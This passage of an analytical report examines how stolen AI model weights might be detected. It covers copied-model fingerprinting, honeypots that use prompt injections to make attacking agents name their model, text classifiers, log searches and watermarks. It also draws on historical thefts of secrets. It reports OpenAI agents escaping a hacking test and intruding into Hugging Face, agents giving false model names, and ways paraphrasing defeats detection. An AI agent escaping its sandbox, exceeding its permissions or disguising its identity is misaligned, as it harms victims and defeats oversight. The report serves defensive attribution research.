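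Suspects can also object that an accuser has rigged the comparison. In *SELF*, Zhang and colleagues rigged an earlier fingerprinting method by choosing input tokens that made an unrelated Qwen model look highly similar to Llama 2. The Pangu tests use no such inputs, but an accuser can still choose a statistic or a set of comparison models that favours the accusation.

### Which evidence is strongest?

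The table ranks the evidence from weakest to strongest as proof that one model contains another's weights:

| Evidence | Where it appeared | What else could produce it | What hiding it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked name or notice | Composer 2, Pangu Pro MoE | Reused code, or a label that someone planted | A few minutes of editing |
| Shared tokenizer | Composer 2, Llama3-V | A copied tokenizer file | Replacing the tokenizer and retraining |
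| Shared rare knowledge | Llama3-V | A leak of the data, or distillation | Knowing what to remove |
| Closely matching weights | Pangu Pro MoE | Identical starting weights | Probably heavy retraining |

Weight statistics belong at the bottom of the table only if the test is as specific as Zhang's. HonestAGI's correlation is weaker evidence than the bamboo characters.

Stronger evidence also requires more access. Fynn needed only Cursor's service, and Du needed that and Moonshot's tokenizer. ModelBest needed its own unpublished data, and Zhang needed the weights of both models.

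### How long exposure took

All four accusations appeared within a week of release:

| Model | Release | Exposure | Response | Days from release to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miqu | About 28 January 2024 | By 31 January | Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak | About 3 |
| Llama3-V | 29 May 2024 | By 2 June | Two authors apologised | At most 4 |
| Pangu Pro MoE | 30 June 2025 | 4 July | Huawei denied copying | 4 |
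| Composer 2 | March 2026 | By 23 March | Cursor confirmed the base model | Probably at most 6 |

The figure for Composer 2 depends on its identifier, which included "0317". If this is a training date of 17 March, as VibecodeHQ thinks likely, Cursor cannot have released the model before then.

These delays start when the public could first examine the model, so they leave out any earlier private use of the weights. Huawei could have worked with Qwen2.5-14B in private for up to nine months before releasing Pangu. Mistral had finished pretraining the model behind Miqu by September 2023, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, so a customer might have had a copy for several months before the leak.

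### The copies that nobody found

The known cases are a biased sample, because a copy enters the record only after someone notices it. They therefore don't show that outsiders usually catch copies within a week. All four models were available to the public, and three had downloadable weights. In three cases, the accusers could also compare the suspect with a published original.

Such a sample can be misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 undisclosed copies. Their makers release 20 and use the other 80 in private. Outsiders expose 15 of the released copies within a week and one of the private copies after two years. The public record would contain 16 cases, 94% of them exposed within a week, even though 84 of the 100 copies remained hidden.

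Recent cases make the bias worse because the only recent copies counted in the average delay are those exposed quickly. A copy released in 2026 that takes three years to expose will not lengthen the average until 2029.

The number of legitimate copies is also growing. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes a series of launches in which prominent American developers built products on Chinese open-weight models. A match with an open-weight model will therefore often have an innocent explanation. A match with an unreleased model would be far more serious, but outsiders would have no original to compare the suspected copy with.

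Admissions also made the known cases look easier to prove than they were. Cursor, Mistral and the Llama3-V developers all confirmed the main facts within days. Huawei did not, and the dispute turned to correlations, p-values and the choice of comparison models. A state that had stolen weights would be more likely to respond as Huawei did, and it would not have to publish the model.

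## Can defenders identify the model behind a cyberattack?

Victims of a cyberattack see only what the attacker's model does on their machines. After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, the company had a long record of the model's actions but still could not identify the model. The model's owner eventually identified it, using a method that probably would not have been available if a thief had been running a stolen copy.

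### How OpenAI recognised its own models

The record of the attacker's actions contained more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the timeline within hours and to list the credentials (passwords and access keys) that the attacker had touched. In its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that the harness appeared to be based on one for security research, but that the company did not know which model was used. It said the model could have been a jailbroken hosted model (one tricked into ignoring its restrictions) or an unrestricted open-weight model.

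Neither was right. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been measuring its models' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off, and they had got out of the test environment. OpenAI later published a technical report with this sequence of events:

| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | OpenAI's agents are active in Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
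| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems, with no apparent link to Hugging Face |
| 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and the two companies compare their findings |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, because it knew the attacker had taken them. Its investigators had also found the network name of an OpenAI server and an account that OpenAI's agents had used on an outside storage service. These matches linked the attack to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's description of the identification does not mention the agents' writing style, habits or skill.

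A thief's attack might leave similar clues, but they would lead to the thief's servers and accounts, and the owner would have no alert of its own to compare with the victim's findings. OpenAI had such an alert, yet it only made the link nine days after the intrusion began. An earlier alert, on 27 June, had led its staff to agents misusing an internal server during the same kind of test, but the staff let the test continue.

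OpenAI's records then showed that an unreleased research model, which only a few employees used, had done most of the work. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, had done some of the rest. An outsider who attributed all 17,000 events to a single model would have been wrong.

The case adds a fifth explanation that doesn't involve theft, which is that the owner's own model acted without permission. If an analyst had somehow recognised the unreleased model from Hugging Face's records alone, theft would have seemed the obvious conclusion, because no customer could rent the model and nobody could download it.

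### Decoys that make an agent write

Honeypots can give defenders better evidence than ordinary logs because the defender chooses what the attacker encounters. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, built one to detect AI agents among attackers. They planted prompt injections, which are instructions addressed to any AI model that reads them. If an attacker followed an instruction that had nothing to do with hacking, the honeypot tried to get the attacker to reveal its own instructions. They also measured how quickly attackers responded to prompts and commands. These methods can distinguish agents from people and simple scripts, but they do not identify the model an agent runs on.

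Newer models often recognise prompt injections. In November 2026, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues used a published injection to ask attacking agents which model they were (*Say Shibboleth*). In 30 attacks by five models, no agent correctly named its model, and many concluded from the injection that they were in a trap. When the researchers made the model's name a required field for connecting to the service, agents gave the correct name in 14 of 15 attacks.

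Their system, Shibboleth, takes its name from a Bible story in which people's pronunciation of a word gives them away. One of its decoys works like this:

1. The decoy appears to hold something valuable, such as access keys for electrical substations.
2. To connect, the agent has to name its model. The decoy refuses placeholders and the names of retired models, and asks again.
3. To get the keys, the agent has to write several short texts, including an operator's log entry and a risk assessment.
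4. The defender accepts the first valid name. If there is none, a program compares the agent's writing with samples from known models.

Refusing some names is necessary because agents often give false ones without being told to. Of the 16,925 names agents gave in the trials, 7,854 (46%) were wrong. On this one decoy, 13 of the 15 models claimed at least once to be a version of Claude from October 2024. An attacker calling itself Claude is therefore very weak evidence that Claude's weights were stolen. Accepting the first valid name identified the right model in 89% of attacks, whereas accepting the first name given, valid or not, would have done so in 76%.

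To compare writing, the program splits each text into overlapping fragments of two to five characters and counts them, giving more weight to fragments that appear in few texts. This turns a text into a long list of numbers. The average over all the texts from one attack is its fingerprint, f. Each known model m has a template, T, which is the average fingerprint of a few sample attacks. The program chooses the model with the highest value of

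cos(f − μ, T_m − μ)

where μ is the average over all the sample attacks. The cosine is 1 if two lists have the same pattern and near 0 if they have nothing in common. Subtracting μ removes what all the models share, such as words about substations. Adding another model takes only a few sample attacks, with no retraining.

Pasquini and colleagues tested 15 models on seven kinds of attack, from looking for weaknesses to getting in unnoticed. Two of the decoys collected both names and writing: the one described above and a "change desk" that pretended to approve changes to a company's systems. The table gives the share of attacks for which each method chose the right model:

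| Evidence | Substation keys | Change desk |
|---|---|---|
| Stated name only | 88% | 90% |
| Writing only | 45% | 54% |
| Writing only, on an unfamiliar kind of task | 36% | 54% |
| Writing only, with an unfamiliar harness | 41% | 51% |
| Valid name if there is one, otherwise writing | 90–91% | 92% |

The high figures in the last row come mostly from agents that stated their model. Guesses based on writing alone were right in about half of the attacks, while random guesses would be right 7% of the time. The right model was among the top three guesses in 67% and 78% of attacks under the most favourable conditions. Some models were much easier to recognise than others. Grok-4.6 was identified from its writing in 81% of its attacks, Claude Opus 5 in 44% and GLM-5.3 in 21%.

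### Recognising the harness

Shibboleth can also identify the harness from how it handles commands. Some harnesses mask part of a password before the model sees it, so the agent later tries to log in with a garbled version. Harnesses also differ in how long they let a slow command run and whether they run several commands at once or one after another. Pasquini and colleagues wrote fixed rules for these differences and tested them on four harnesses. The rules identified the right harness in 92% of attacks.

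This helps defenders follow an attacker from one victim to the next, but it is weak evidence about the weights. Anyone can get all four harnesses, and a thief could connect a stolen model to any of them. A harness that the owner uses only internally would be more informative, because it would suggest either that the owner is running the agent or that someone has taken the owner's software and perhaps its weights too.

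### When the agent hides its name

A thief would probably tell the model not to reveal its name. Pasquini and colleagues simulated this at the change desk with six models, by adding an instruction to give a specific false name:

| Method | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Stated name | 95% | 8% |
| Writing | 81% | 77% |

The models nearly always gave the false name, but the instruction to do so had little effect on their writing. That is encouraging, although 77% accuracy is probably higher than a defender should expect in practice. The test used six models and one kind of task, and the program already had samples of each model doing that task with the same harness. In the wider trial, the program identified the right model from writing alone about half the time. The instruction also concerned only the name, and an attacker who knew about the method could try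 to disguise the writing as well.

The researchers suggest accepting the model name an agent gives only if the defender has a template for that model, and otherwise identifying the model from the agent's writing. This raised accuracy from 8% to 79% when agents gave false names. But it worked because all three false names belonged to models outside the 15 with templates. An agent that falsely gave the name of one of those 15 would pass the check.

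The stricter rule has another drawback, which matters more for detecting theft. In a small trial on the open internet, the decoys caught an agent that Shibboleth identified as DeepSeek-V4.1, which was not among the 15 models it had templates for. It can only have based this identification on the name the agent gave. Under the stricter rule, it would have ignored that name and chosen the listed model with the most similar writing.

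Attackers may avoid the decoys altogether. Pasquini and colleagues cite an AI hacking tool that recognised 97% of open-source honeypots when its instructions described what to look for, and 19% without that description. They respond with a largely automatic process for designing new decoys, in which AI agents attack each version and then explain in an interview what made them suspicious.

### Models that are not on the list

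Ediga and Chattopadhyay's *Trace* (2026) used the commands that agents typed on a honeypot to identify the right model family in 98% of attacks, a higher figure than Shibboleth's. Commands are useful evidence because ordinary victims also record them, and the attacker does not have to fill in a form. But the test was easier, as Pasquini and colleagues point out. It covered only seven families, with one model from each, all attacking the same target, and the program was trained on the same kind of attacks it was tested on. The 98% therefore does not show that commands identify models better than prose does.

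Both systems choose from a list of known models. Shibboleth's writing test always picks the nearest template, even if the true model has no template. OpenAI's research model was not on any outsider's list in July, so a system like these would have picked a different model. If it had picked GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have identified the right company only by luck.

A program can instead have the option of answering "unknown". Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Known By Their Actions*, using agents that browse websites. For each model in turn, they trained a program on all the other models, then checked whether it flagged the missing one as unknown or mistook it for a familiar one. Pasquini and colleagues held back tasks and harnesses in their main trials, but not models, so their accuracy figures do not measure performance on unfamiliar models.

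Even a reliable "unknown" result would have several explanations. The model could be stolen and unreleased, a new open-weight model, or a familiar one that someone has trained further. A stolen model might also fail to match its owner's template if the thief has retrained it.

The list also includes few of the strongest closed models, whose theft matters most, because those models refused to carry out the attacks. Pasquini and colleagues could use Claude Opus 5 only through a programme for approved cybersecurity work. A model's owner does not have this difficulty, and could run each new model against the decoys before release, keep the templates secret, and compare them with attacks that defenders report.

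A match would still need careful interpretation. Suppose the writing test is right half the time, and spreads its errors evenly over the other 14 models on a list of 15. The likelihood ratio for a match with the owner's unreleased model is then:

0.5 / (0.5 / 14) = 14

If one attack in 1,000 used that model, a match would raise the probability from 0.1% to about 1.4%, so most matches would be false. In practice, the error rate would vary between models, and a model from the same developer might produce many more false matches than this. The test would be more useful on a few attacks that already looked suspicious than on everything a honeypot collects.

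### How the attacker got the model

Even a correct identification leaves open how the attacker got the model. For a closed model, the owner can help narrow down the possibilities:

| How the attacker runs the model | Would the owner's records contain the attack? | Could attacks continue after the owner shuts the model down? |
|---|---|---|
| Account with the owner, including a stolen or resold one | Yes | No |
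| Account with a cloud partner | Perhaps only the partner's would | Only if the partner keeps the model running |
| The owner's own test | Yes | No |
| Published weights | No | Yes |
| Stolen weights | No | Yes |

The model's owner can search its records for unusual commands from the attack, just as it would search for a test sentence sent to a suspicious product. If the model is closed and neither the owner nor its cloud partners find a match, a stolen copy becomes much more plausible, provided that defenders identified the model correctly and the records are complete.

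Shutting down a model can also help show whether someone else has a copy. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all use of the research model involved in the Hugging Face intrusion and isolated its weights. Any later attack by that model would have required a copy outside the company's control. Shutting down a popular product for this purpose is hardly practical, but its owner can block suspected accounts. If the attacks continue unchanged, the attacker may be using other accounts, a different model or a copy of the weights.

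Attackers' mistakes can provide more direct evidence. According to Pasquini and colleagues, in July 2026 Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, identified a DeepSeek model and its harness from session logs and settings the attacker had left exposed. A harness's settings normally include the address of the model it uses, so they could show whether the model was running on a commercial service or on the attacker's own machine, which can't be determined from writing style or commands.

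### What an attacker's skill shows

Hugging Face had correctly suspected a frontier lab because the agent was sophisticated. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale in a more restricted form, had reproduced part of the same attack. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6 Astra, which came later, was not involved. Models with very different abilities can therefore seem sophisticated, including some that are not secret.

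Most of the recent growth in AI-assisted attacks can be explained without stolen weights. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in these attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC attributed the rise largely to widely available attack harnesses, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who resell access to hosted models. The harnesses work faster and search more thoroughly than human attackers. But the weaknesses they exploit are not new, and the NCSC thinks good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

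An increase in the number or speed of attacks is therefore poor evidence of theft. But the NCSC's account is biased towards attacks that somebody noticed. The NCSC describes current harnesses as noisy and easy to detect, and warns that future ones may be stealthier. A state with a stolen model would have more reason than most criminals to avoid detection, so its attacks could be missing from the account.

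Cheap models are good enough to attack many targets. Tracebit (2026), a security vendor, gave agents limited access to a test system on Amazon's cloud and two hours to steal data, run code or gain more control. Without decoys in the system, agents using Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber reached at least one of these goals in 39 of 40 attempts. Security vendors benefit from making the threat look serious, and one test system can't represent every company's systems. Still, if nearly every model can succeed against a target, a successful attack on it doesn't show which model the attacker has.

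Single steps of an attack are similarly uninformative. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on short tasks:

| Type of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

A successful attempt to find and exploit a flaw is only 1.18 times (100/85) as likely with Astra as with Sol, so seeing one success barely helps defenders tell the two apart, even though Astra is much stronger. Astra was also no better at avoiding detection, so a thief with a more capable model would not necessarily be harder to notice.

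Models differ much more in long attacks on well-defended networks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated network called Zero Energy with stronger security than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into it in every completed attempt, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and took about five hours. A real company might be harder to break into, because the models faced no active defenders, AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets.

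If an AI agent did the same to a real network of that standard without human help, analysts could rule out most models. They would still have to consider a customer who had bypassed the safeguards, an approved tester, the model's owner, and a similar model from another developer. They would also need to be sure that no human had helped, because the best state hackers can break into well-defended networks without AI, and stolen hacking tools have sometimes given less skilled groups similar abilities.

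Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of states with a stolen frontier model would carry out an attack of this kind within a year, and that 3% of comparable states without one would by other means. The likelihood ratio is 10, so observing such an attack would raise a 2% probability of theft to about 17%. The same attack would be more surprising from a criminal group with no record of such work, but it would also be more likely than a state to have bought access to a hosted model.

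This kind of evidence also loses value quickly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network, and by December AISI needed a much harder network to test the best models. AISI has estimated that open-weight models are four to seven months behind in hacking. If that gap holds, within about half a year anyone will be able to download a model with a skill that only a few closed models have today.

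The most suspicious attack would be one that showed abilities no publicly available model yet had. To recognise it, analysts would need to know what the leading developers' unreleased models could do at the time, and the developers might not want to tell them. A thief can also avoid standing out by choosing easier targets, because an attack that used a stolen frontier model against an ordinary company could look much like one that used a freely downloadable model.

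## Can propaganda or other published text be traced to a stolen copy?

Influence operations, which try to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them, leave analysts far more text than cyberattacks do. With enough text, a program can often identify which model produced it. But a customer's text and a thief's text look alike because they come from the same weights. To tell them apart, the model's owner would have to show that its own servers did not produce the text.

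### How a classifier recognises a model

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to identify which of five vendors' models wrote a text: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 responses from each model to the same prompts, using 10,000 for training and the other 1,000 for testing. The classifier identified the right model for 97.1% of the test responses, compared with 20% for random guessing.

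To find out which features mattered, they removed parts of the text and trained the classifier again:

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full responses | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, such as headings, lists and bold text | 73.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Word choice is enough to identify which model wrote most responses. GPT-4o often used "certainly" and "such as", while Claude tended to use "according to" and "based on" and used less bold text.

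Short texts are harder to trace. Accuracy was about 50% when the classifier received only the first token of each response, and it improved little beyond 256 tokens (about 190 words). Many social media posts are shorter than that. They also seldom begin like a chatbot's answer, so the first-token result probably doesn't apply to them.

The classifier's accuracy was still 91.4% after another model paraphrased the responses and 91.8% after it translated them into Chinese, but only 58.1% after it summarised them. However, Sun and colleagues retrained the classifier on text rewritten in the same way. An investigator seldom knows how a propagandist has edited a text, so accuracy would probably be lower in practice.

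Propagandists do edit their text. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an article on a Ghanaian news site from which someone had removed ChatGPT's em-dashes, leaving garbled sentences. Removing them would hide one well-known sign of ChatGPT's writing, but the table suggests that a classifier could still work without punctuation.

Like the programs that identify attacking agents, a classifier can attribute text from a model missing from its training data to one that was included. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT. The owner of a stolen, unreleased model could train its own classifier to recognize that model, but the classifier might then confuse it with a similar model already on sale. Among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, a classifier identified the right one only 59.8%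 of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Distillation can also mislead a classifier, because it passes on style. Sun and colleagues trained one copy of a Qwen model on Llama's responses and another on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the two apart with 98.9% accuracy.

### False alarms in a million posts

False matches are an even bigger problem in a search of posts than in a search of products, because there are far more posts. Suppose that a stolen copy of an unreleased model wrote 1,000 of a million posts. The classifier recognises 97% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

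- Posts correctly flagged: 1,000 × 0.97 = 970
- Posts wrongly flagged: 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990
- Share of flagged posts that the stolen copy wrote: 970 / 10,960 = 9%

If the stolen copy had written none of the posts, the classifier would still flag 10,000.

An error rate of 1% may also be too optimistic, because people write many of the posts and the five-model test included no human writing. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) describes simpler classifiers that learned to separate human text from one model's text. In one set of tests, they mistook between 1% and 56% of the human texts for machine writing, depending on the model. A stricter threshold would have prevented some of these errors, but it would also have missed more machine-written text.

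Analysts could reduce false alarms by judging all of an account's posts together, but the errors within an account would not be independent. The classifier would repeatedly flag someone who naturally writes like the model, so 50 flagged posts from one account are much weaker evidence than 50 flagged posts from unrelated accounts.

### Searching the owner's logs

If the classifier correctly attributes a text to the owner's model, the owner can search its logs for that text, as it would for commands from a cyberattack. If the text isn't there, that would suggest a stolen copy wrote it.

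In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023), Krishna, Song and colleagues developed such a search for a different purpose, to recognise AI-generated text after someone had paraphrased it. The owner stores everything its model writes. A search program then finds the stored text that shares the most words with the suspect text, giving more weight to rare words, and reports a match if the overlap is large enough.

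One test of this search used 15 million stored texts, with a threshold at which 1% of human-written texts matched by mistake. The search found 97.3% of paraphrased passages in the style of books and 80.4% of those in the style of Wikipedia. In another test, with 2 million stored texts, it found fewer than 25% of paraphrases when it had only 20 tokens to search with. Unedited text is easier to trace because the search can find an exact copy.

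By one estimate, storing ChatGPT's output at its 2023 volume would take 5 terabytes a month, and one search would take 130 seconds on a laptop. Checking a million posts would therefore take the laptop about four years. The model's owner has much faster computers, but it would still make sense to check only posts that already looked suspicious.

No published work appears to propose using a missing log entry as evidence of theft, so this use is an inference from the method. With this use, a search that misses a customer's paraphrase would make the customer look like a thief, and a mistaken match would hide a real theft.

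### Looking for a missing watermark

The owner's servers can also add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, as the model generates text. A common method uses a secret rule to label some tokens "green" and makes the model slightly more likely to choose them. A detector that uses the same rule then counts the green tokens.

Suppose half of all tokens are green by chance. A text of 200 tokens should then have about 100 green ones, and the probability of 140 or more is below one in ten million. In a 20-token post, the same proportion would be 14 green tokens, and chance alone would produce at least that many about one time in 17. The watermark is therefore much easier to detect in an article than in a short post.

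Someone running the bare weights would not apply the owner's secret watermarking rule, so the text would have no watermark. Nobody seems to have proposed using a missing watermark to detect theft. It could be evidence only if the owner watermarked all of the model's output, including output served through cloud partners.

Paraphrasing can remove a watermark too. In one of Krishna and colleagues' tests, heavy paraphrasing reduced detection from 100% to 57.2%. Their results give a rough idea of how strongly a failed search would favour a stolen copy over a customer who had paraphrased the text. The table assumes that each check wrongly finds a match for 1% of a stolen copy's texts:

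| Check that finds nothing | Customers' paraphrases it would miss | Likelihood ratio for a stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| Log search, book-style text | 2.7% | 37 |
| Log search, Wikipedia-style text | 19.6% | 5 |
| Watermark, after heavy paraphrasing | 42.8% | 2.3 |
| Log search, 20-token text | More than 75% | Less than 1.3 |

These figures come from separate experiments with older models, so they are only a guide. Analysts should not multiply the ratios for the two checks, because the same heavy paraphrasing could defeat both. The 2023 survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* cites a test in which five rounds of paraphrasing reduced the accuracy of log searches by 75%.

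Both checks also depend on the classifier having identified the right model. Suppose the model in the earlier example is on sale, and customers used it to write 50,000 of the million posts. The classifier flags 48,500 of these, and a log search that finds 95% of those leaves 2,425. But the search also leaves about 9,400 of the classifier's false alarms, since the owner's logs don't contain text by people or other companies' models. Only about 7.5% of the remaining posts would come from the stolen copy.

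The closest published idea to these checks is to test for the presence of a watermark. *Wide Flat Minimum Watermarking for Robust Ownership Verification of GANs* (2023) proposes training a watermark into the weights of an image generator. A stolen copy would then add the watermark to its images, and the owner could look for it in images gathered from the internet.

An owner could in principle use both kinds of watermark, one in the weights and one added by its servers. Text with only the weights' watermark would point to a copy running elsewhere, provided that this watermark survived any further training. Traces of the servers' watermark in a rival's model would instead suggest distillation, as would traces of answers that the owner had subtly altered. *ModelShield* (2024) describes how a model trained on watermarked answers produces more of the watermarked tokens than a model that wasn't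 trained on them.

### How investigators have found influence operations

Investigators have found more of the publicly reported operations through account records than through the text. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations that used Claude. Anthropic found seven through its own detection systems or investigations and two through outside tips, one from researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner and the other from OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) had said its own approach "focuses on patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

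The accounts contained information that would never appear in a published post. Iranian operators hid their location with foreign phone numbers and software that disguised their internet addresses, but repeatedly named their institutions in conversations with Claude. An operator in Bangladesh ran a program called "fake_news_3.py". If the operators had used stolen weights, the conversations would have stayed on their own machines.

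Published text has mostly helped investigators confirm what they had seen in user accounts on the developers' own services. Anthropic found a post by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Africa that matched Claude's output exactly. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a user linked to the Russian network Rybar had generated seven tweets with one prompt, and that six of them had appeared on X under different accounts. In both cases, investigators could start from the model's output and look for it online. To detect a stolen copy, they would have to start from a post and show that no account on the developer's service had generated it.

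OpenAI has made judgements of that kind. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused, but the user later asked it to edit a report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI found matching memes and comments online and judged that its models had probably not generated them. The user had also described running the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 locally, which could explain the content without any theft.

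OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a similar result. A group of X accounts falsely claimed that someone had compromised ChatGPT users' data, and none of the accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models. OpenAI connected the group to a Chinese operation because the group's accounts reposted and interacted with the operation's accounts.

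OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the clearest case that began with text. An investigation of AI-generated social media posts led OpenAI to a supposed research institute in Israel. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of other people's work. Another article referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", the coalition's usual nickname, so the phrase was probably a bad machine translation. The phrase was good evidence of the writer's language, but it didn't show which model, if any, had written the article.

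Even a model owner with account records may not find the published text. Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that influence actors had used AI to draft articles and produce other material, but that Google had not found this content in circulation.

These reports give a biased picture of how investigators find influence operations. Model owners wrote them, mainly about people who had used their services, so most of the evidence naturally came from user accounts.

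### How much a frontier model adds

A better model seems to add little to the reach of propaganda. Of the six Rybar tweets, one received more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and another received 57 views on an account with 827 followers. The same model wrote both from the same prompt. Anthropic likewise found that most of the content in its nine cases attracted little or no genuine engagement, and that the widest reach came through state media. Google Threat Intelligence Group found no breakthrough capabilities in influence campaigns.

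AI saves a lot of work. One Claude account supplied about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. But this only requires competent news rewriting, which many open-weight models can do. None of the nine operations used Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, although access restrictions and safeguards may partly explain this.

More capable models could matter more in private conversations. An operation linked to an Iranian opposition group had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate the activist's style and talk to the activist's contacts. A more capable model might do this more convincingly, but analysts would see the conversations only if a contact or the messaging service shared them.

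Stolen weights would mainly give a propagandist secrecy, which an open-weight model also offers, without the risk of stealing anything. A state that had stolen a frontier model would therefore have little reason to use it for propaganda, so AI-written propaganda is weak evidence that a state has stolen one.

The exception would be an operation whose long, unedited articles matched an unreleased model but did not appear in the logs of the model's owner or its partners.

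## How long did it take to notice earlier stolen secrets in use?

Nobody has publicly confirmed covert use of stolen weights, so the best evidence on how long it might go unnoticed comes from older secrets. Outsiders exposed the known copies of AI models within about a week, but anyone could examine those models. In older cases involving weapons, hacking tools and codebreaking, the thief often kept the secret to itself, and noticing its use took anywhere from days to decades.

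The delay also depends on whether one is waiting to detect a capability or to establish that it came from the owner's secret. Outsiders can notice that someone has or is using a capability years before anyone establishes theft, and sometimes nobody ever does.

| Secret | Taken | First known use | Use noticed | Theft established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design of the American plutonium bomb | June 1945 | Laboratory work from 1945, test on 29 August 1949 | 3 September 1949 | January 1950 |
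| B-29 bomber, copied as the Tu-4 | July to November 1944 | First flight in May 1947 | 3 August 1947 | The same day |
| US hacking tools used by the Buckeye group | By March 2016 | 31 March 2016 | By September 2018 | Never |
| US hacking tool copied as Jian | By October 2014 | 2014 or 2015 | By March 2017 | February 2021, for the copying |
| Hacking tools made by Trenchant | From April 2022 | Unknown | October 2024 | August 2025 |
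| Workings of the German Enigma cipher machine | From 1931 | December 1932 | Never during the war | 1974, when the story became widely known |

Six cases are too few to give a useful average. They also leave out any secret whose use has never been discovered, so long delays are probably more common than the table suggests.

### The Soviet bomb test

In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American nuclear laboratory in Los Alamos, gave a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists worked with this and other intelligence for four years. On 29 August 1949 they exploded a close copy of the American design in Kazakhstan.

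Five days later, a US weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters. Some substances in the dust decay faster than others, so chemists could use their proportions to estimate when the explosion happened. They also concluded that the bomb used plutonium. President Truman announced the test on 23 September. Fallout had revealed the test quickly, but the four years of laboratory work had released nothing comparable.

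The first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, looked like a capability jump to American analysts. In July of that year, the CIA had considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. If that is right, the bomb would have arrived in 1950 or 1951 without spying, still two or three years ahead of the CIA's forecast. Anyone who blamed the whole surprise on spies would have correctly inferred that spying had occurred but overestimated how much it explained.

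The fallout could not show where the design had come from. Britain and the United States already knew of some atomic espionage, because a Soviet cipher clerk who defected in Canada in 1945 had exposed the physicist Alan Nunn May. The evidence against another physicist, Klaus Fuchs, came from Soviet telegrams that American codebreakers had worked on for years, in a programme now known as Venona. A 1944 telegram described a paper Fuchs had written and led investigators to him in September 1949.

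They could not use the telegram in court without revealing that they could read Soviet messages, so a British interrogator tried to get Fuchs to confess, which he did on 24 January 1950, 148 days after the test. The decrypted telegrams, which the US government did not publish until 1995, also pointed to Theodore Hall, another Los Alamos physicist. Hall did not confess when the FBI questioned him and never faced trial. An owner or a government can therefore be fairly sure of a theft for decades without being able to say so publicly.

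### A bomber that anyone could recognise

Three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East between July and November 1944. The Soviet Union, then neutral in the war with Japan, kept them. Andrei Tupolev's design bureau took one apart and copied it as the Tu-4, which first flew on 19 May 1947.

On 3 August 1947, Western observers at an air show near Moscow saw three Tu-4s, which could have been the three bombers that the United States had lost. Then a fourth plane appeared, a passenger version with the same wings and tail, and the lost bombers could no longer account for all the planes. The Americans had known since 1944 where their bombers were, so they didn't need to investigate where the design came from. This was 76 days after the Tu-4's first flight and just over three years after the first of the American bombers landed in the Soviet Union.

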